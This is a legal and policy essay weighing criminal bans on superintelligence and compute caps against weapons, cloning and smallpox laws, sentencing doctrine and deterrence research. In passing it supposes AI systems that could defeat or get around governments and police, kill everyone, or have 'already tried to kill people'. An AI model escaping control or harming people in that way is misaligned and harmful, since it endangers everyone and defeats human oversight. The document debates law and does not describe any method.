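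AI chips resemble uranium in that few factories make them, a large training run needs thousands of them, and inspectors can count them. But chips become more useful for building dangerous models as training methods improve, whereas the energy a kilogram of uranium-235 can release by fission stays the same. Chips also have millions of legitimate users, so a law could not treat everyone who wants them as a suspect.

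Finished weights are more like a virus, because anyone with one copy can make more. A portable drive could hold several copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. Copying weights is easier than growing a virus, since it needs no laboratory, and someone can send the file abroad over the internet in minutes. This is a reason to concentrate on preventing the training run, because after a leak police could enforce a ban on possession only against the people they found.

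The smallpox law defines variola, the smallpox virus, as "a virus", so it does not ban the virus's genetic sequence, which scientists published in the 1990s. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail, so a written sequence can become dangerous once someone has the equipment and skill to turn it into an organism. A model's weights are also information, but a computer can run them directly. A law against possessing an AI model would therefore have to ban a file, which the smallpox law avoids.

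The smallpox law also shows that a precise number can still leave doubt about what a law covers. It applies to any derivative of the main smallpox virus that keeps more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. Related viruses share much of that sequence, including vaccinia, the virus used in the vaccine. The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008) concluded that the law does not cover naturally occurring relatives such as vaccinia and cowpox. Without that reading, people working with the vaccine might have feared a minimum prison sentence of 25 years.

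Applying the 85 per cent rule to derived models would not work. Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight by a tiny amount, so a model might share no exact weights with its parent and still behave almost identically. A court would need the record of how the developer made the model.

### A weapon, a reactor or something else?

Congress could ban private atomic weapons outright because there is no peaceful reason to own one. But many models trained with 10^25 operations have peaceful uses, such as writing software and answering medical questions. The purpose tests in the biological and chemical weapons laws would not help much with a general-purpose model either.

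The ban on superintelligence itself is closer to the rule against keeping smallpox. If a system could destroy humanity and nobody knew how to control it, a private company would have no more reason to keep it than to keep smallpox. Opponents would answer that superintelligence, unlike smallpox, might cure diseases or design better batteries. The two sides would have to agree on whether anyone could control the system before they could agree on which law the ban resembles.

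The chemical weapons law exempts officials who keep weapons awaiting destruction, and otherwise innocent people who seize a weapon in an emergency to destroy it. The AI bill would put a new department in charge of destroying superintelligence, so it needs a similar exemption for staff who hold the weights until they are destroyed. It should also protect an engineer who finds a forbidden model on her employer's computers, cuts off its internet access and calls the police.

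Two official repositories still hold the smallpox virus for research. A government laboratory could similarly keep a few dangerous models under guard, but a model, unlike the virus, could become more capable while researchers study it.

### A danger that nobody has demonstrated

Legislators who restricted nuclear, biological and chemical weapons knew that atomic bombs, pathogens and poison gas killed people, and disagreed mainly about how to control them. The danger of superintelligence, by contrast, is a prediction, and informed people disagree about whether it is correct. The United States had already destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century, and armies had used poison gas in several wars before most countries agreed to ban it.

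Genetic engineering raised a similar dispute in the 1970s. Biologists had learned to move genes between organisms and feared that they might create new diseases, so in 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to stop some experiments. Work resumed under official guidelines, which the government relaxed as experience showed that the risks were smaller than feared. Officials could do this quickly because the rules were guidelines attached to research funding. If Congress had passed a permanent ban with a 20-year sentence, scientists would have had to wait for it to change the law. Supporters of an AI ban can reply that the biologists had time to learn from experiments, whereas a single experiment with superintelligence might cause human extinction.

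### The ban on cloning people

Human reproductive cloning is a useful comparison because legislators banned it before anyone had credibly done it, and because a cloned child is not a weapon. In Britain, a 1990 Act regulated embryos but described them in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not use. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law that made placing such an embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Higher courts later ruled that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos.

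The ban did not stop research. British scientists may clone human embryos under a licence, but no licence can let them keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Breaking that limit is also a crime, with the same maximum sentence of ten years. Parliament chose the limit because scientists could follow it and inspectors could check it, not because an embryo becomes a person on day 15. The best argument for a compute cap is also that developers could follow it and inspectors could check it. However, better training methods make the models allowed under a fixed cap more capable each year, while a 14-day-old embryo stays at the same stage of development.

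Other countries have set very different maximum sentences for human cloning. Germany's is five years. France treats reproductive cloning as a "crime against the human species", with up to 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million. A democracy can therefore set a longer sentence than the AI bill does, even for creating something that might hurt nobody. The United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed one in 2001 and again in 2003, each time with up to ten years in prison, but the Senate passed neither. Nearly all senators opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree about cloning embryos for research. An AI ban could fail in the same way if legislators agree about superintelligence but not about research on smaller systems.

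Cloning bans are also easier to obey. A company would gain little by cloning a person, while the first company to build a controllable superintelligence might become enormously rich. Governments are also tempted to build one, but they have no military reason to clone people.

### How a chemical weapons law reached a quarrel between friends

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online, and spread them on Haynes's car, mailbox and front door at least 24 times over several months. Haynes noticed the chemicals nearly every time, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

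Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty. On a literal reading, they had a strong case because the chemicals were toxic and she had used them to hurt someone, which is not a peaceful purpose. She received a six-year sentence.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Six held that the law did not apply. They noted that an ordinary person would not call the chemicals Bond put on a doorknob a chemical weapon, and that states normally deal with local assaults. Congress would have had to say clearly that it wanted the federal government to take over such cases. The other three thought the law's words plainly covered Bond, but that Congress had no power to punish her in this way. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that the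 majority had rewritten a clear law and left people unsure what it now meant.

The case is a warning about the AI bill's list of traits. Read literally, the bill's ban on possession could cover the student who downloaded a 70-billion-parameter model and then discovered that it was good at hacking. A court might follow *Bond* and decide that nobody would ordinarily call her laptop a threat to humanity. But her argument would be weaker than Bond's, because states have no long tradition of policing AI models and the bill would expressly name the hacking ability. Bond also waited seven years after her arrest for the Supreme Court to clear her of the chemical weapons charges.

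Congress could protect the student by exempting people who hold a copy of a model that its developer released lawfully, unless an official has told them to delete it. Britain's 1974 Act has a different safeguard, requiring prosecutors in England and Wales to get the Attorney General's consent before bringing a charge. A senior official must therefore decide whether a case is worth treating as a weapons crime. A consent requirement might have spared someone like Bond, but a narrower law would be safer because it would depend less on an official's judgement.

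### Treaties that require criminal laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make what it forbids a crime, including when their own citizens do it abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention is less specific, requiring members to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent such weapons. The US Senate approved that treaty in 1974, but Congress did not pass the criminal law to carry it out until 1990. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly binds governments. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, while the other members promise not to acquire any.

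In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, a few months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every country, whether or not it has joined the weapons treaties, to adopt and enforce laws that ban private people and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing. Each country sets its own sentences, and some have been slow to pass the laws.

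The UN Security Council could adopt a resolution on superintelligence similar to Resolution 1540, which would be faster than negotiating a treaty with nearly 200 governments. It would need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Resolution 1540 is aimed at "non-State actors", so a similar resolution would cover OpenAI or a private laboratory in Shenzhen, but not the US or Chinese army.

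### What weapons inspectors can and cannot find

The IAEA checks nuclear material against each country's own declarations and uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Iraq, an NPT member whose declared sites passed inspection, still ran a secret enrichment programme until the Gulf War of 1991. Many countries have since accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Officials who counted only registered AI chips could similarly miss training on unregistered ones.

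Chemical weapons inspections extend well into ordinary industry. In Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects information on certain toxic chemicals from companies and universities and declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit British sites. Ministers must also report to Parliament on how the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is working, and the department published its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) in July. A similar report on AI would show the public how often inspectors visited and how many permits officials refused.

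Under the chemical treaty, any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote against it, so a suspected country cannot block it alone. MIRI's draft AI agreement has a weaker rule, under which an inspection would need a unanimous vote in favour. Members of the chemical treaty have avoided demanding surprise inspections, perhaps for fear of political retaliation. The United States also weakened the system at home with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. When an owner refuses entry, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine visit and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a surprise one.

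The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. Governments later tried to negotiate an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors could miss real weapons work and still expose commercial secrets. Inspectors of research on AI training methods would face the same problem, because that research also looks like ordinary science and is commercially valuable.

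### Crimes committed abroad

A country's criminal laws normally apply only in its own territory, and American courts presume that Congress intended this unless it clearly says otherwise. Congress did so in the weapons laws. The ban on atomic weapons applies to people "inside or outside of the United States", and American courts can hear a case if it has one of the links to the country listed in the law, such as an American offender, an American victim abroad or damage to US government property. The law on nuclear material also covers foreigners whom the authorities later find in the United States, even if the offence took place entirely abroad.

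Suppose Congress used similar wording in an AI ban, and an American engineer moved to Dubai to train the 400-billion-parameter model. The ban would still apply to her because of her nationality. It would not apply to a French engineer working beside her unless the law included some other link to the United States. If he rented chips in Virginia from his flat in Paris, part of the crime would take place in the United States, and prosecutors could charge him too. A company incorporated in Dubai would not count as American just because its owners were, but American directors who ordered the training run could be personally liable. Britain's 1974 Act similarly covers British nationals and British companies abroad.

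Criminal charges have little effect if the country that brings them cannot arrest the accused. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a country without a training ban would have no duty to extradite an engineer charged under another country's ban. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile programme, and the government offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. He was in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Such charges can still make it risky to travel or use foreign banks, which might matter to a scientist who wants to attend conferences and work abroad.

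### If a major country stays outside

The nuclear treaty has survived without several important countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but by the 2020s only nine did. The treaty is part of the reason, along with export controls and the alliances that let many countries rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs.

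A partial AI ban could have similar benefits. It would reduce the number of companies attempting the largest training runs, and member countries could refuse to sell chips to non-members. Even if China didn't join, an American law would prevent a disaster from starting in an American laboratory.

The history of nuclear weapons gives no reason to think that a partial ban on AI training would be enough. Countries without nuclear weapons can live beside countries that have them because the owners expect retaliation if they attack. The threat of retaliation does not prevent accidents, and supporters of an AI ban fear a system that kills everyone, including the people who built it. If they are right, a ban that left nine countries with superintelligence, as many as now have nuclear weapons, would have failed, and even one might be too many. If they are wrong, the countries that obeyed the ban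 would have given up valuable technology while a rival gained it. In either case, a country deciding whether to join would care much more about whether the few states able to train the largest models had joined than about the total number of members.

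## Would life imprisonment be lawful, fair and effective?

No named researcher or campaigner appears to have called for life imprisonment simply for exceeding a compute cap. The nearest proposal comes from the campaign group ControlAI, which wants British courts to be able to impose life sentences for developing superintelligence. A life sentence is the most severe penalty a legislature could consider for breaking a cap.

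### The British proposal

Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligent system could go to prison "for a term up to life". Such a system is one that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The same maximum would apply to people who intentionally work on AI that does AI research largely by itself. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

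The draft does not cap computing power. Ministers would only monitor it, and a cloud provider that failed to keep the required records would pay a civil penalty. The start-up whose training run finished 7 per cent over 10^25 operations would therefore not commit an offence just because of the run's size.

The start-up's engineer could still face life imprisonment if the extra training made the model noticeably better at hacking and the start-up had neglected precautions set by ministers. Hacking is one of four "precursor skills" in the draft, along with manipulating people, obtaining money and developing dangerous technology. A court would presume from the improvement that there had been a substantial risk of superintelligence. Neglecting the precautions would normally be enough to prove "reckless disregard" of that risk.

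She could be convicted even if she hadn't noticed the risk, because the draft's definition of reckless disregard includes failing to give the risk "due consideration". In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, abandoned a similar test for criminal damage. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread to the building. The judges held that a person is reckless only if he is aware of the risk. ControlAI's draft would bring back something like the old test for an offence that carries the highest penalty in British law.

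On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drawn up by ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* mentions only "large fines or imprisonment" and quotes a slightly different definition, so Sobel's version may no longer include the life sentence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the bill might not secure an international agreement on its own, but would force the government to confront the danger.

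Other campaigners have asked for limits but not life sentences. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a global compute cap, an international research body and safety evaluations before critical experiments. MIRI's suggestion about crimes against humanity comes closer, since the International Criminal Court can impose life imprisonment for extremely grave crimes, but MIRI's draft doesn't specify a sentence.

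### How long a sentence will American courts accept?

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments. The Supreme Court has read this as a ban on prison sentences "grossly disproportionate" to the crime, but adults who challenge their sentences on this ground almost never win.

Ronald Harmelin had no previous felony convictions when Michigan police found 672 grams of cocaine in his car. State law required life without parole for that amount, whatever the circumstances. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. Two of the five thought the Eighth Amendment did not require proportionate prison terms. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other three, set out the test that courts now use. A judge first compares the seriousness of the crime with the severity of the sentence. The judge then compares the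 sentence with those for other crimes in the same state, and for the same crime elsewhere, only if it looks grossly disproportionate.

The Court also upheld Gary Ewing's sentence of 25 years to life in *Ewing v. California* (2003). Ewing had stolen three golf clubs worth $399 each, and he received the sentence under California's "three strikes" law because he had earlier convictions for burglary and robbery. The Court reasoned that a state may decide to lock up people who keep committing serious crimes.

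The main successful challenge by an adult is *Solem v. Helm* (1983). Jerry Helm had written a bad cheque for $100 and had six earlier convictions for non-violent felonies. South Dakota sentenced him to life without parole, and the Court struck down the sentence by one vote.

*Graham v. Florida* (2010) banned life without parole for anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime and did not commit homicide. Terrance Graham had taken part in an armed burglary at 16 and then broke the terms of his probation. An official report recommended at most four years in prison, and prosecutors asked for 30 on the main charge. The judge chose life, which meant life without parole because Florida had abolished parole. Under the ruling, a 17-year-old who trained an illegal model could not receive that sentence if nobody died. The Court also observed that people who do not kill, intend to kill or foresee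 a death deserve less severe punishment than murderers. An adult engineer could quote that observation but could not rely on it as a rule.

Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed after October 1987, so a life sentence for such a crime means life without parole. A prisoner can be released early only for exceptional reasons, such as a terminal illness, or by a presidential pardon.

An executive who knowingly trained a model that his own tests showed to be uncontrollable would probably lose an Eighth Amendment challenge to such a sentence. Kennedy accepted Michigan's view that Harmelin's cocaine threatened many people he would never meet, and Congress could say the same about the model. The start-up's engineer has a better case, because she recklessly exceeded the limit by 7 per cent, had no criminal record and hurt nobody. Kennedy also cited evidence linking drugs with violence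 and death, whereas nobody can show that training runs just over 10^25 operations have led to either. If a judge got as far as comparing sentences, the engineer could mention that running a nuclear reactor without a licence carries at most ten years. She might still lose, because the Court has struck down an adult's prison term as disproportionate only once, in *Solem*, since it began comparing sentences this way.

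State courts can be more generous. A year after *Harmelin*, Michigan's own supreme court struck down the same drug penalty under the state constitution.

### Life sentences in Europe

European judges assess a life sentence mainly by whether the prisoner has any prospect of release. *Vinter v. United Kingdom* (2013) concerned three murderers serving "whole life orders". Only the government could release them, and its published policy limited release to prisoners who were dying or seriously incapacitated. The European Court of Human Rights found that these sentences violated the ban on inhuman treatment, because a prisoner serving life must have a real possibility of release and a review of whether keeping him in prison still serves a purpose. The Court pointed to international support for a first review within 25 years. It accepted the British system in 2017, after English judges had interpreted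 the government's power of release more broadly.

ControlAI's proposal would satisfy *Vinter* in most cases, because an ordinary British life sentence includes a minimum term set by the judge. If the head of an illegal project received life with a minimum of eight years, the Parole Board could release him after that time if it thought he was no longer dangerous, though he could go back to prison if he broke the conditions of his release. A life sentence in London could therefore mean far less time in prison than one in Texas. The draft would also make judges consider the offender's seniority, precautions and cooperation.

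The European Court also accepts that a grossly disproportionate sentence can be inhuman treatment, but expects this only on "rare and unique occasions". Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sounds stricter. It says that "the severity of penalties must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence", and it applies when a member state enforces EU law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice used it against a Bulgarian law that set a minimum of five years in prison for certain trademark offences. A high maximum is easier to defend than a high minimum, since a judge can still give a minor offender a short sentence. If the EU banned large training runs and a member state punished violations with mandatory life imprisonment, that penalty would probably be unlawful under Article 49.

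An American life sentence could also make extradition harder. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Belgium for sending a terrorism suspect to the United States, where he faced possible life imprisonment without adequate review. The court relaxed its approach in 2022 and now requires suspects to show first that they face a real risk of such a sentence. Portugal's constitution forbids life imprisonment, so Portuguese courts would want assurances before extraditing an engineer. A 20-year maximum, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, would avoid this objection.

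### The argument from expected harm

The simplest argument for life imprisonment multiplies the harm of a disaster by its probability. Murder can bring a life sentence, and a training run that might kill everyone puts about 8 billion lives at risk. If p is the probability that one illegal run kills everyone, then:

Expected deaths = p × 8,000,000,000

If training a neural network has a one in 8 billion chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as for a murder. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000. On this view, even someone who thinks disaster extremely unlikely should accept that the crime is far worse than murder.

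Some AI experts put the danger well above one in a million. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, personally thinks the chance that AI kills all humans is "&gt;10% within the next decade". Yudkowsky went further in TIME, writing that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die.

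A sentencing judge would need the probability for one defendant's run, but these estimates are about AI as a whole or a machine that nobody has built. If Hubinger's 10 per cent is right and 1,000 large runs share the risk equally, each has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, or 800,000 expected deaths. But the risk differs between runs. The start-up's run used about half the computation of GPT-4, which the public has used since 2023, so it may have added almost nothing to the danger. An experimental system that rewrites its own training code might account for much more than an equal share. No expert could tell a jury which figure to use, and the possible answers range from nearly zero to billions of deaths.

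Supporters can reply that the sentence would be the same over most of that range, but this is also the flaw in the argument. If a one in a million chance is enough for life imprisonment, evidence that the real chance is a thousand times smaller would not reduce the sentence, because eight expected deaths would still be enough, so the defendant could do almost nothing to get a lower one.

### Punishing people for danger alone

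The law does punish people who create a danger and are lucky enough to hurt nobody. The maximum sentences vary widely:

| Offence | If nobody is hurt | If someone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous driving (England) | 2 years | Life |
| Tampering with food or medicine with extreme indifference to danger (US federal law) | 10 years | Life |
| Damaging property while reckless about endangering life (England) | Life | Life |
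| Making explosives with intent to endanger life (England) | Life | Life |

ControlAI's best precedent is the English law on damaging property, which allows life imprisonment for recklessness even if nobody is hurt. That law is usually applied to arson, and everybody knows that burning an occupied house can kill. A person who starts such a fire also chooses to put particular people in danger. The start-up's engineer knew that she might break a rule about computation, which is different from knowing that she might kill someone. If legislators want to treat her like an arsonist, they should require proof that she knew about the danger.

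Suppose a biologist carelessly handles a virus, with a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is ten expected deaths, so applying the argument equally would require a life sentence for her too. Few legislators would accept this for a single lapse in a government-funded laboratory.

The argument also applies equally to licensed and illegal training runs. Once the pause in the 2026 bill ended, a company with a charter could train a model that people at a company without one might go to prison for training. If both companies took the same precautions, the expected deaths would be the same. The second company's extra guilt comes from avoiding inspection. This is wrong because inspectors might have found a fault, but how serious it is depends on how much inspection would have reduced the risk, not on the number of people in the world.

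### An argument with no upper limit

The volunteer in the earlier example left her home computer running and supplied less than one ten-thousandth of the start-up's computation. If the run's expected death toll were 800,000, her share could be nearly 80. By this reasoning, she deserves a heavier sentence than most serial killers, and a supplier of cooling pumps or an accountant might too.

The same is true of scientists who never train a large model. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes research into more efficient algorithms as "a lethal poison for humanity". Anyone who agreed with this and accepted the expected-harm argument would have to consider life imprisonment for publishing a paper. The argument also supports the death penalty, or punishing an engineer's family, if either would make a disaster slightly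 less likely.

Most theories of punishment avoid this by limiting the sentence according to the offender's guilt. Norval Morris, an American criminologist, argued that a sentence should never exceed what the offender deserves, but that judges may consider deterrence and public safety within that limit. Under his approach, the scale of a possible catastrophe can justify strict inspections and early intervention against everyone, but it can justify a long sentence only for people who understood the risk.

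A ceiling on sentences also has a practical purpose. If passing the cap brings a life sentence, a company that has just passed it risks no heavier penalty by training for another two months, removing the safety measures or publishing the weights. Penalties that rise with the danger give it a reason to stop at each step. Life imprisonment might then suit someone who knowingly released a model that had already tried to kill people.

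### What is known about long sentences and deterrence

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in "Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century" (2013) and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents enough crime to justify the cost.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to laws with different sentences, so they study cases where the threatened sentence changes suddenly. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young people in Florida, who face much longer sentences from their 18th birthday, when they move into the adult courts. They estimated that offending fell by only about 2 per cent at 18, whereas a strong deterrent effect should have produced a sharp drop in arrests.

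Other studies have found larger effects. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared Californians who had two convictions under the three-strikes law with similar people who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of only one. The first group, who faced 25 years to life for the next offence, had 17 to 20 per cent fewer arrests. In 2006, Italy released prisoners early in a mass pardon, on the condition that anyone who reoffended would also serve the rest of the old sentence. Francesco Drago and colleagues found that each additional month left on that sentence reduced reoffending by a little over 1 per cent. Longer sentences therefore have some deterrent effect, especially when people know exactly what they face.

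The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is stronger. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found about 75 per cent fewer car thefts on the guarded blocks. This was a good test because the police were posted to prevent terrorism, not in response to car theft. However, a programme in Hawaii that gave probationers short, certain jail terms for each violation did very well in its first randomised trial but did not reduce reoffending in a later trial at four sites elsewhere in the United States.

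These studies mostly concern young men, thieves and people on probation. An AI executive has lawyers, plans months ahead and has a career to lose, so he may respond more than a car thief does to the penalty set in law. But he may also trust his lawyers to protect him, or believe that his model will save the world. Evidence about corporate crime is more limited, because researchers usually see only the violations that regulators discover, or ask managers what they would do in an imaginary case. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled dozens of such studies in 2016 and found no clear effect from punishment alone. Offending fell most consistently where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties.

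### A small chance of life or a large chance of five years

Suppose a 35-year-old executive who expects to live to 80 is thinking of ordering an illegal training run. Under one law, he has a 5 per cent chance of being convicted and sentenced to life without parole, which for him means 45 years. Under another, he has a 60 per cent chance of being convicted and sentenced to five years in prison.

| | 5% chance of life | 60% chance of five years |
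|---|---|---|
| Expected years in prison | 2.25 | 3 |
| The same, if each year counts 5% less than the one before | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Offenders convicted out of 100 | 5 | 60 |

The second row reflects that people usually care less about the distant future. Prison at 70 might seem quite remote to him, while five years starting soon would mean losing his job and missing much of his children's childhood.

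A life sentence could deter someone more than a five-year sentence with 12 times the chance of conviction, but only if life in prison seems more than 12 times as bad to them as five years. Some people would feel that way about dying in prison.

The last row matters most if officials catch offenders by finding runs in progress, because they would then stop five of every 100 illegal runs under the first law and 60 under the second. If even one run in 100 could be catastrophic, the first law is a poor defence, however severe its penalty, because 95 of the 100 would still finish.

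A legislature could combine the two by threatening life imprisonment with a 60 per cent chance of conviction. The expected sentence would be 27 years, and it would exceed the milder law's three years until the chance of conviction fell below 7 per cent. If later years count less, as in the second row, the chance would have to fall below about 15 per cent. So a life sentence might deter more people even if it made convictions much rarer. But if convictions became rarer because people reported fewer runs, it would also let more runs finish.

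Life imprisonment could also protect the public by permanently keeping a determined researcher away from computers. That would be valuable if she were one of very few people who knew how to build a superintelligence, but a company with several hundred skilled staff could replace her. Her knowledge would also go out of date quickly, so most of the benefit would come in the first few years.

### Whistleblowers, juries and guilty pleas

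The threat of a life sentence would make an engineer who took part in an illegal training run even less willing to report it, and a friend might hesitate to report her.

ControlAI's draft bill would require ministers to protect whistleblowers, give immunity to those who acted in good faith and tried to prevent the violation, and reduce the liability of people who help to expose someone else's crime before they are under investigation themselves. But the draft has two mistakes, both easy to correct. The immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement, while the offence of developing superintelligence is in a different part. Read literally, the immunity would not protect an informer from the life sentence. The offences would also take effect three months after the bill became law, although ministers would have six months to write the rules on immunity.

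A severe penalty can encourage people to report a crime if they can rely on immunity for doing so. The US Justice Department offers immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, and to its employees who cooperate. Members then fear that another will confess first, and longer possible sentences increase that fear. An AI law could copy this, but it would need to guarantee immunity in its text, since few engineers would risk their freedom on a prosecutor's goodwill.

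Harsh penalties have also made juries reluctant to convict. In 18th-century England, when stealing goods above a certain value could bring the death penalty, jurors often valued expensive goods at just below that threshold. Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson compared verdicts at London's Old Bailey between 1715 and 1900 for crimes that stopped carrying the death penalty and crimes whose punishment had not changed. Juries generally became more willing to convict once the death penalty was removed. The effect would probably be smaller today, because modern American jurors usually don't learn what sentence the defendant faces and life imprisonment is less severe than death. But many jurors would have heard of a law that imposed life imprisonment for training a neural network.

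Most American defendants plead guilty and never face a jury. Kentucky charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty, and threatened to charge him as a repeat offender if he didn't, which meant life in prison. Hayes refused, lost at trial and received a life sentence. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). An engineer facing the same choice might accept five years to avoid any chance of life, even with a good defence about how to count the operations. Courts would then have fewer opportunities to settle what the law means.

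### Fines, bans and orders to stop

Large fines work well against companies with large revenues. ControlAI's draft would let courts fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. Suppose these fines applied to a compute cap, and the company training the 400-billion-parameter model had a turnover of £20 billion. It could owe up to £2 billion, plus daily fines of up to about £2.7 million, which would total about £167 million over the 61 days above the cap.

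A start-up with rich investors and no sales would pay no daily fine, and at most £18 million in total. Renting 10,000 chips for 25 days at $2 per chip per hour costs $12 million. Investors who expected a breakthrough might budget for the fine. A legislature could close this gap by basing fines on the money invested in the company or on the cost of the run.

Losing a licence is a serious threat to a company that wants to keep working on AI, and officials can suspend one within days if the law provides a quick appeal. That threat doesn't deter a group that never applied for a licence. Personal bans reach individuals without sending them to prison. British courts can already disqualify people from being company directors for up to 15 years, and an engineer might fear a ten-year ban from the AI industry almost as much as a short sentence. However, she could escape the ban by taking her skills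 to a country with no cap on training.

Strict civil liability for the harm a model causes would encourage a company to take precautions against accidents whose damages it could pay. A company worth £1 billion can lose only £1 billion, whether its model harms a thousand people or everyone. Compulsory insurance would help with larger accidents, because insurers would inspect the company before agreeing to cover it, but no insurer could cover human extinction.

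For a run already in progress, an order to stop is the most useful of these tools. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop using particular chips if she reasonably believed that it was breaking the law and might contribute to superintelligence. In an emergency, she could do so for up to six months even if the company had broken no rule. Ignoring either order would carry up to two years in prison. If the company training the 400-billion-parameter model received an order on day ten and obeyed it, the run would stop two weeks before it passed the cap, whereas a criminal trial might begin a year after the model was finished.
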